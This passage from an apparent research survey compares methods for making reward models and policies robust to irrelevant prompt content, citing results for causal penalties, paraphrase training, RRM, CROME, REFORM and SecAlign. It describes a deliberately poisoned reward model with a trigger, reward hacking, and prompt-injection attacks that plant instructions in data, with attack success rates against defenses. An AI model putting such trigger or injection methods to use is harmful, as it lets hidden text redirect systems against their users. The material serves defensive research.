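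That measure exaggerates the difference. A policy that independently produced the phrase in 97% of its responses would produce it in all 50 responses for only about 22% of prompts, so the result is compatible with a policy that still produces the phrase almost every time. The user's suggestion is also correct here, so agreeing with it is accurate.

In the length test, the researchers report that stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. The other two tests are more relevant to distractors because their irrelevant variable is in the prompt.

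In the concept test, the prompt asks the model to classify a review as positive or negative. The researchers filtered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food, which gives the model a shortcut. A bias score then measures how far the trained policy leans toward one label when the concept appears, with zero meaning no lean. Averaged over three concepts per dataset, and ignoring the direction of the lean, the results are:

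| Reviews | Bias: ordinary | Bias: conditional | Bias: unconditional | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: conditional | Accuracy: unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| IMDB | 18.2 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |

Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. On Yelp, the conditional penalty nearly removed the bias and raised accuracy by 28 points. On IMDB, it cut the bias by two thirds, but accuracy fell to 57.6%, not far above chance. Random guessing would show no bias, so the reduction on IMDB may come as much from lost sensitivity as from invariance.

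The discrimination test measures how much gender, race and age affect a policy's decisions about people. The average effect fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Of the tests run on methods that split or constrain a representation during training, these two come closest to measuring the effect of irrelevant prompt content. But both measure a policy's answers, and neither checks whether a reward model's ranking of two fixed responses changes.

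### The price of naming the variable

A developer who uses this penalty needs a value of $Z$ for every training example, which is easy to get for features a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which corrects scores after training, uses such features, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Usernames and links would be just as easy to find. But labeling a prompt as "contains an unrelated question" requires judging relevance, which the reward model was supposed to learn to do.

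Finer distinctions also require more comparisons, each based on less data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues grouped demographic terms into 60 bins, which gives 1,770 pairs of distributions to compare. A badly chosen variable also removes relevant information. One test question asks whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. Doctors may have medical reasons to consider age, and a penalty that equalized scores across ages would discard that information.

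Naming the variable doesn't guarantee a better result on it either. When Yang and colleagues used response length as the variable in this penalty, the spread across length groups was 0.09, three times CausalRM's.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, also specify the biases in advance, but they train a policy directly. Their method, CNRPO, needs a small extra dataset for each bias. The policy first learns to show the bias whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. In the main training, the policy's preference for the chosen response when the trigger is present enters the DPO loss as a positive offset, so the policy learns less from pairs where the bias already favors the chosen response.

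When 30% of preferences were biased toward length, CNRPO's responses averaged 363 tokens and DPO's averaged 407. CNRPO's responses beat the starting model's in 48.9% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 36.2%. A rival method, rDPO, won 57.0% with longer responses. The experiments cover length and harmfulness but not distractors, and CNRPO depends on teaching the policy to react to a meaningless token in the prompt.

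### Finding unstable features in a finished model

Retraining a reward model isn't always possible. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and analyzes its hidden states using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The researchers made three kinds of edits that should not change which response is better. They reworded the responses, added stock phrases of praise or warning to them, or inserted a trigger into the prompt of a model deliberately poisoned to react to it. They kept the response pairs whose ranking flipped.

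A small classifier then distinguished the flipped pairs from the originals using the difference in features between the two responses. On dialogue data, it was 92–98% accurate across all models and edits. The same classifier applied to raw hidden states was 51–56% accurate for rewordings and 54% for the trigger. When a different language model did the rewording, the feature-based classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so part of its accuracy was specific to the original rewriter.

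The comparison also leaves out edited pairs whose ranking stayed the same. Without them, we can't tell whether the classifier detects instability or just the edit. If it detects just the edit, it would flag a harmless username as readily as one that changes the ranking.

One correction method, steering, suppresses the 200 features that the edits activated most. The other, a correction head, learns a weight for every feature and adds the weighted sum to the score. The table shows the percentage of flipped pairs that each method corrected and the percentage of original pairs still ranked correctly afterward. The original pairs start at 100% because the researchers used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly.

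| Model and edit | Steering: flips fixed | Steering: originals kept | Correction head: flips fixed | Correction head: originals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B, rewording | 29.5 | 85.8 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-V2 8B, phrases | 25.2 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Poisoned 7B, rewording | 35.4 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 98.1 |
| Poisoned 7B, phrases | 50.4 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Poisoned 7B, trigger | 95.1 | 95.6 | 21.3 | 97.7 |

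Whether a correction does more good than harm depends on how common such edits are. For rewordings on the Skywork model, the correction head fixes 20.5% of flips and breaks 6.2% of originals, so it fixes more pairs than it breaks only if flips make up more than about 23% of the two groups combined. For phrases, the threshold is under 5%. Steering can also reduce accuracy more broadly. It lowered a 4B Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83% to about 60%, whereas the correction head never lowered any model's accuracy there by more than 0.8 points.

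The trigger is the only change in this study made to the prompt alone, so it is the only direct test of irrelevant prompt text. It shows that such text can leave a distinct trace in the features and that suppressing the trace can restore the ranking. But poisoning had trained the model to reverse its ranking when the trigger appeared, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary distractor to leave such a concentrated trace.

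### Evidence for a real split

To find out what one channel of a finished reward model still contains, a tester can train a new classifier on it, called a probe. This checks separation more directly than the model's accuracy, which can be high even if the representation hasn't separated anything. A probe is needed even when the adversary fails during training, because a new classifier may still succeed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), an adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, about chance, while a new classifier with the same design and data reached 56.0%.

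Linear probes can also miss information that a nonlinear probe would find. Suppose one number in the leftover channel is 0 for every poor response and either 2 or −2, equally often, for every good one. No linear predictor can use it, but its square separates the two groups perfectly. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found something similar in trained networks. After a feature was suppressed, linear probes were near chance, but a probe made of decision trees still scored about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CausalRM's adversary is linear, and Yang and colleagues don't report training a new probe on either channel. For distractors, it would be more useful to test whether the reward channel encodes the irrelevant content.

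Even that probe would show only what the channel contains, not whether the score depends on it. Swapping parts of the representation between examples can test this causally. *CLEAR* (2025) does this with images, combining the content variable of one picture with the style variable of another and examining the output. In CausalRM, swapping only the leftover channel between two examples would be uninformative, because the score never depends on that channel and the test would always succeed. A tester could instead rebuild a hidden state from one example's reward channel and another's leftover channel, encode it again, and check whether the score matches that of the first example. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, can already swap internal activations between two responses and measure the change in score. None of the papers discussed here reports a swap that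 rebuilds and re-encodes the hidden state.

A third possibility is ablation, if it removes information from a finished model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recommends this because a change in behavior shows that the model was using the removed information. Yang and colleagues' ablations remove terms from the training loss, so they show that the terms help but not what the channels hold. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closest to the recommended test. Suppressing the selected features fixed 95.1% of the flips caused by the trigger, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features, so the selected features did carry the trigger's effect. For flips caused by rewording, suppressing random features worked almost as well as suppressing selected ones (34.8% against 35.4%).

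### The same words in another prompt

A split could pass all of these tests on one set of prompts and still fail on another. "Do elephants fly?" is a distractor when it follows the request about even numbers, but it is the whole request when a user types it alone. Steering suppresses the same 200 features in every prompt. If those features included the ones for elephants, the reward model would handle the combined prompt better but lose information it needs to score answers to the elephant question. A penalty on mentions of elephants has the same flaw.

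CausalRM isn't fixed in this way, because the hidden state it divides already depends on the whole prompt. But the division is only a linear layer, so it can separate relevant from irrelevant content only if the language model has already distinguished them while processing both questions together.

The crossed test described earlier would detect a fixed split. The answer about elephants should score higher than the rule for even numbers when the prompt is only "Do elephants fly?", but lower under the combined prompt if the user added that question by accident.

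## Learning robustness from altered training data

A developer can also change the reward model's training examples instead of its design. If two examples differ only in something irrelevant and have the same label, training pushes the model toward ignoring the difference. These methods don't infer the user's intent, but someone has to decide beforehand which differences are irrelevant.

### A penalty for reacting to a paraphrase

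Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy along with their benchmark. They trained on HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response, and had Llama 3 70B write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response $y$. With $s$ for the human rating (HelpSteer2 has five per response, but one is enough to show the idea), the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

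The first term fits the response's score to the rating, and the second penalizes any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. If the rating is 4 and the model gives the response 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.3, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 2.5. A second model, trained for comparison, treats the paraphrase as one more response with a rating of 4. Its loss for the same scores would be only 0.53, so training pushes the two scores together much less strongly.

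The table shows ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones, in percent, and the drop between them in points.

| Subset | Original: ordinary | Original: penalty | Altered: ordinary | Altered: penalty | Drop: ordinary | Drop: paraphrases as extra data | Drop: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 16.6 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
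| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 20.7 | 18.2 | 15.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat and Chat Hard, partly because accuracy on the original pairs was lower. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points because accuracy rose by 4.3 points on altered pairs and fell by 3.1 points on the originals. On Safety, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both kinds of pairs, so its smaller drop is not an advantage.

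Oddly, the penalty sometimes helped least with paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing only shrank from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop under the other changes shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. This may be partly because the benchmark also paraphrases the prompt, which the training never did. The pattern suggests that the penalty makes scores less dependent on exact wording in general.

This would also explain why the penalty helped with text inserted in the prompt. In the Ignore Above test, which pastes the chosen response into the prompt with a note to ignore it, accuracy fell less as $\alpha$ increased. A model that relies less on exact wording might be less affected when a response repeats the pasted text. The same model would not necessarily be less affected by an unrelated question. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing prompts, which worked less well in preliminary trials.

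The more robust reward model also selected better responses. Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses and, separately, to choose responses for fine-tuning a policy. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the results beat those from an ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of responses within three tokens of each other in length, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each of these three rates comes from 100 to 250 pairs and is uncertain by 6 to 10 points, so the advantage at similar length is likely but not certain.

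### Recombining prompts and responses

Paraphrasing keeps each response with its own prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, mix them up instead, so that an artifact stops being a reliable sign of the better response. RRM, the robust reward model that served as a baseline for CARP, labels the new pairs by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original winner still wins.
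- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if people originally rejected it.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Suppose the data contain two prompts, a request for a rule about even numbers and a request for a snail recipe. Each has a good response and a bad one, and both good responses happen to open with "Sure, here is the response:". In the original data, that phrase predicts the winner every time. Under the prompt about even numbers, the four responses now form six pairs:

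| Pair | Label | The response with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, wrong rule | Correct rule wins | Wins |
| Correct rule, good recipe | Correct rule wins | Both have it |
| Correct rule, bad recipe | Correct rule wins | Wins |
| Wrong rule, good recipe | Wrong rule wins | Loses |
| Wrong rule, bad recipe | Wrong rule wins | Neither has it |
| Good recipe, bad recipe | Tie | Ties |

In the four pairs where only one response has the phrase, that response wins twice, loses once and ties once. Counting a tie as half a win, the phrase now predicts the winner 62.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues draw responses from two other prompts instead of one, which lowers the figure to 56%.

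However, a reward model can fit all of these labels and still reward the phrase. It could give every off-topic response a 0, every on-topic response a 10, and an extra point to on-topic responses that contain the phrase. The two recipes then tie at 0, both rules beat both recipes, and the phrase still determines whether the correct rule or the wrong one scores higher. Recombination can't rule this out, because it creates no new comparisons between two on-topic responses. But ignoring the phrase is a simpler solution, and the model may well learn it first.

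The full method creates 14 new pairs for each original one. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the ordinary model must have been that far off on about a third of the new pairs it scored. Many of these were probably ties, where an ordinary model still scores one irrelevant response above the other.

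They trained a model based on Gemma 2 9B that compares two responses directly. Its RewardBench average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, gaining 14 points on Chat Hard but losing 4 on Reasoning. A policy trained with DPO on its choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary model's choices, and its responses were almost 30% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one.

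Those pairs train the model to rank off-topic responses last, but they mostly teach it coarse distinctions. A snail recipe is easy to recognize as the wrong answer to a question about numbers, and random recombination will rarely put an answer about elephants under a prompt that mentions elephants. If it did, that answer would lose to anything written for the prompt, whatever the user wanted, because RRM judges relevance by where a response came from.

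### Changing one quality at a time

CROME, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), supplies the close comparisons that RRM lacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that make a response good, such as accuracy, then rewrites responses to be better or worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible. For example, it might replace the correct rule for even numbers with a wrong one in nearly the same words. The reward model should score the original higher, and it can't use length or the opening phrase to tell the two apart.

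A rewrite can still change an artifact by accident. A clearer response may also be longer, for example. The researchers therefore place pairs of responses, including the rewritten ones, under an unrelated question and label them as ties. The training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \lambda = 1,$$

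where $m$ is the margin between the two responses. A tied pair contributes 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.55 at a margin of 3 in either direction, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

The numbers are average accuracies, in percent, for models based on Gemma 2 9B. "Held-out pairs" come from UltraFeedback, the same dataset as the training pairs. The researchers rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original data weren't available.

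| Reward model | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, CROME | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, CROME | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

CROME did best on reWordBench in both designs but was slightly worse on held-out pairs. The gap between the last two columns roughly measures how much the alterations lower scores, although the two benchmarks average their results differently. For the Bradley–Terry models, the gap is 17.7 points with ordinary training, 17.8 with RRM and 15.7 with CROME. RRM's higher score on reWordBench therefore reflects better overall performance more than greater robustness, and part of CROME's improvement also reflects better overall performance.

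In the pairwise design, CROME ranked first on 21 of 23 transformations. The results for Ignore Above and Ignore Below appear only in a chart without numerical values, so the size of any gain on either is hard to judge. No training example contained a pasted answer with a note to ignore it.

Every kind of tied pair the researchers tried did better than using none, but the best kind depended on the benchmark. Pairing two responses with an unrelated question and labeling them a tie gave the best RewardBench average. Rewriting the worse response to match the better one in quality, then labeling the two a tie, gave the best reWordBench result. Tying a response to its own paraphrase, the method closest to the penalty of Wu and colleagues, was best on neither benchmark.

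CROME depends heavily on the model that writes the examples. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the reWordBench average fell to 67.9%, and the advantage over RRM shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. They attribute CROME's strength more to its causal method than to the knowledge of the model writing the examples, but the loss of more than half the advantage suggests that both matter. The method also requires several model calls for each original pair.

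### Searching for the model's own mistakes

Rewrites chosen in advance may miss the weaknesses of a particular reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model itself to find them. In their method, REFORM, a policy trained on the preferences generates a response one token at a time. At each step, REFORM picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that leads to a low reward, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a good response that the reward model scores badly. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses that score well.

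REFORM keeps a new response only if it reverses a ranking, then adds it to the training data with the correct label. It does this for the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. Since each pair can yield a good and a bad variant, the dataset grows by about 10%. Starting from a dataset of 42,537 pairs, REFORM used 46,790 and RRM used 340,296.

They tested the new models on longer responses and on responses with harmful words repeated, misspelled or capitalized. On average, accuracy fell less than for an ordinary model or RRM, though REFORM did slightly worse with capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the sampling error for 512 test pairs.

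The automatic labels are a weak point because the search looks for good responses that the reward model scores low, and some of those low scores may be correct. If so, REFORM trains the model to ignore a real fault. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new responses in practice. They don't claim that the method finds every failure.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) likewise adds responses designed to fool the reward model, and reports better resistance to reward hacking and better policies. It also found RRM's recombined pairs effective. Both searches change only the response. A developer could instead find damaging distractors by searching for unrelated sentences that reverse a ranking when added to the prompt.

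*HARVE* (2026) uses such examples to edit a reward model without retraining it. It takes a small set of good responses and matching versions that exploit the reward model, and finds the directions in the hidden state that separate them. It then removes those directions from the final linear layer, so the score no longer depends on them. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did. But the edit is the same for every prompt, so it has the same weakness as the steering method described earlier.

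### Injected instructions and the marked boundary

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) trains a policy to resist text in its input, whereas the methods so far teach a reward model about responses. This makes it the closest in form to training on distractors. Each input has two marked parts, an instruction from a trusted source and data from elsewhere, such as a web page. To build a preference pair, SecAlign adds an unrelated instruction from another training example to the data. The chosen response follows the original instruction, and the rejected response follows the added one. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

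The paper's example closely resembles the elephant prompt. The instruction is to write a Python function, and the data is "Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist?" The chosen response is a function that tests for prime numbers, and the rejected one is "No, dinosaurs are extinct."

The label is reliable because of the boundary between the user's request and the web page's text. If 100 people ask for a summary of a web page that contains "Do elephants fly?", the model should not treat that question as an instruction from any of them, because none of them wrote it. A program can therefore create the labels by joining strings, without a person judging what is relevant.

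Suppose the same 100 people type the question themselves, after the request about even numbers. Both sentences are now in the trusted part of the prompt, so SecAlign's rule gives no reason to ignore either one. Nothing in the prompt shows whether a user is one of the eighty who want only the first answered or one of the twenty who want both. A developer could train on such prompts and always choose the response that ignores the second question, but that label would be a guess about what the user wants.

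Even for outside text, the boundary doesn't determine whether the user wants an instruction followed. In one task from a standard test of AI agents, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions in it. Those instructions are part of the data, so a model that ignored every instruction in its data would fail the task.

The boundary between trusted and untrusted text also has to hold. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, assumes that the agent knows which inputs to trust and puts each in the right field, and that outside text can't leave its field. A developer who builds the agent can usually arrange this, but a user who copies a web page into a message puts untrusted text in the trusted field.

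### What the defense achieves and costs

In the first study of SecAlign, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Mistral 7B and 97% of the time against an undefended Llama 3 8B. SecAlign lowered these rates to 1% and 8%, with no loss in win rate on AlpacaEval 2. StruQ, an earlier defense that trains only on the right response, lowered them to 27% and 45%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to SecAlign's use of rejected responses. A language model can produce so many different texts that making the right one more likely does little to make a particular wrong one less likely.

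Larger tests revealed a serious flaw in SecAlign. It always put the added instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When an agent's prompt starts with its rules and ends with the user's message, the last instruction is the user's request. One defended model answered such a request with an empty message.

To fix this, *Meta-SecAlign* puts the added instruction at the beginning of the data in about half the examples. The undefended model also writes its own chosen and rejected responses, so that training doesn't pull it toward another model's style. The table shows results in percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The second and third versions use the model's own responses.

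| Measure | Undefended | Added instruction always last | Position varied | Position varied, responses by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 | 57.7 |
| Web tasks completed (WASP) | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Science questions correct (GPQA Diamond) | 50.0 | 38.9 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Successful attacks (SEP) | 99.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 36.2 |
| Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 7.7 |

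Varying the position raised the completion rate on tool-use tasks by 69 percentage points, with almost no loss of security. The new rate is well above the undefended model's, so the training must have changed more than the model's response to attacks. A-IPO may have learned a similar position shortcut from ATTACK-PREF.

Low attack success rates can also be misleading when a model does very little. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign on 40 harmless tasks. The model completed 2, the same number as the undefended model, and every attack failed against both. Attacks failed against the undefended model because it was too weak at using tools to carry out anyone's instructions, not because it was secure.

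The strongest attacks that adapt to the defense still succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, according to *SecPO* (2026). *SecPO* attributes this partly to the DPO loss, which ties the policy to an undefended reference model that is easy to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because every label in the training data favors the trusted instruction, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 1 already multiplies the odds of the right response by about 22,000 relative to the reference model. *SecPO* also points to the simulated attacks used in training, which are far simpler than adaptive ones.

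Other recent work finds similar limits. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links the shortcuts that such training produces to false refusals and worse results on harmless inputs. *LocalAlign* (2026) tries to make the training generalize better by generating harder examples, and uses Meta-SecAlign as its strongest fine-tuned baseline. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies SecAlign's method to Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers. Attacks still succeeded 21%, 50% and 57% of the time on three tests. SecAlign's developers had left reasoning models for future work, so these results mostly show how far the original method extends.

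### What each method must know in advance

The methods differ in what the developer must decide before training and in whether any training prompt contains irrelevant text alongside the real request.

| Method | What the developer assumes | What training alters | Irrelevant text added to training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | A paraphrase is as good as the original | The response | No |
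| RRM | A response is relevant only to its own prompt | Which prompt goes with which responses | No |
| CROME | A language model can name the qualities that matter and change one at a time | One quality of the response, and the prompt in tied pairs | No |
| REFORM | The two policies reliably write good and bad responses | The response | No |
| SecAlign | The system marks which text is data | The data | Yes, as injected instructions |

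SecAlign requires the most exact knowledge of the irrelevant content, so its use is the narrowest. Within that use it generalizes well, since training on general instructions also protected agents that browse the web and call tools. The paraphrase penalty and CROME assume less about the irrelevant content and helped with many changes that were not in their training data, though most of these were typos, rewordings and edits to code. Reward models already lose little accuracy to usernames and links, so there is little room to improve there, and the Ignore tests mix irrelevant text with a real instruction. None of these experiments shows that a reward model trained this way would keep its ranking when someone adds an unrelated question.

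Training on that case directly would be simple. Let $x'$ be the prompt $x$ with an unrelated question added, and keep the same two responses. A developer could add the penalty

$$\big(m(x') - m(x)\big)^2$$

to the Bradley–Terry loss, where $m$ is the margin between the responses under each prompt. If the question about elephants lowers both scores by 3, the penalty is zero. If it shrinks the margin from 3 to 0.5, the penalty is 6.25. This asks for less than equal scores would, and it allows the model to treat a cluttered prompt as harder to answer well.

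Results from SecAlign suggest two precautions. The added question should appear in different positions, so that the model can't learn to ignore the end of the prompt. The data should also include prompts in which the user wants two questions answered, with one response that answers both and one that skips a question, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore second questions. The penalty for answering the added question would still be wrong for anyone who typed that question on purpose.
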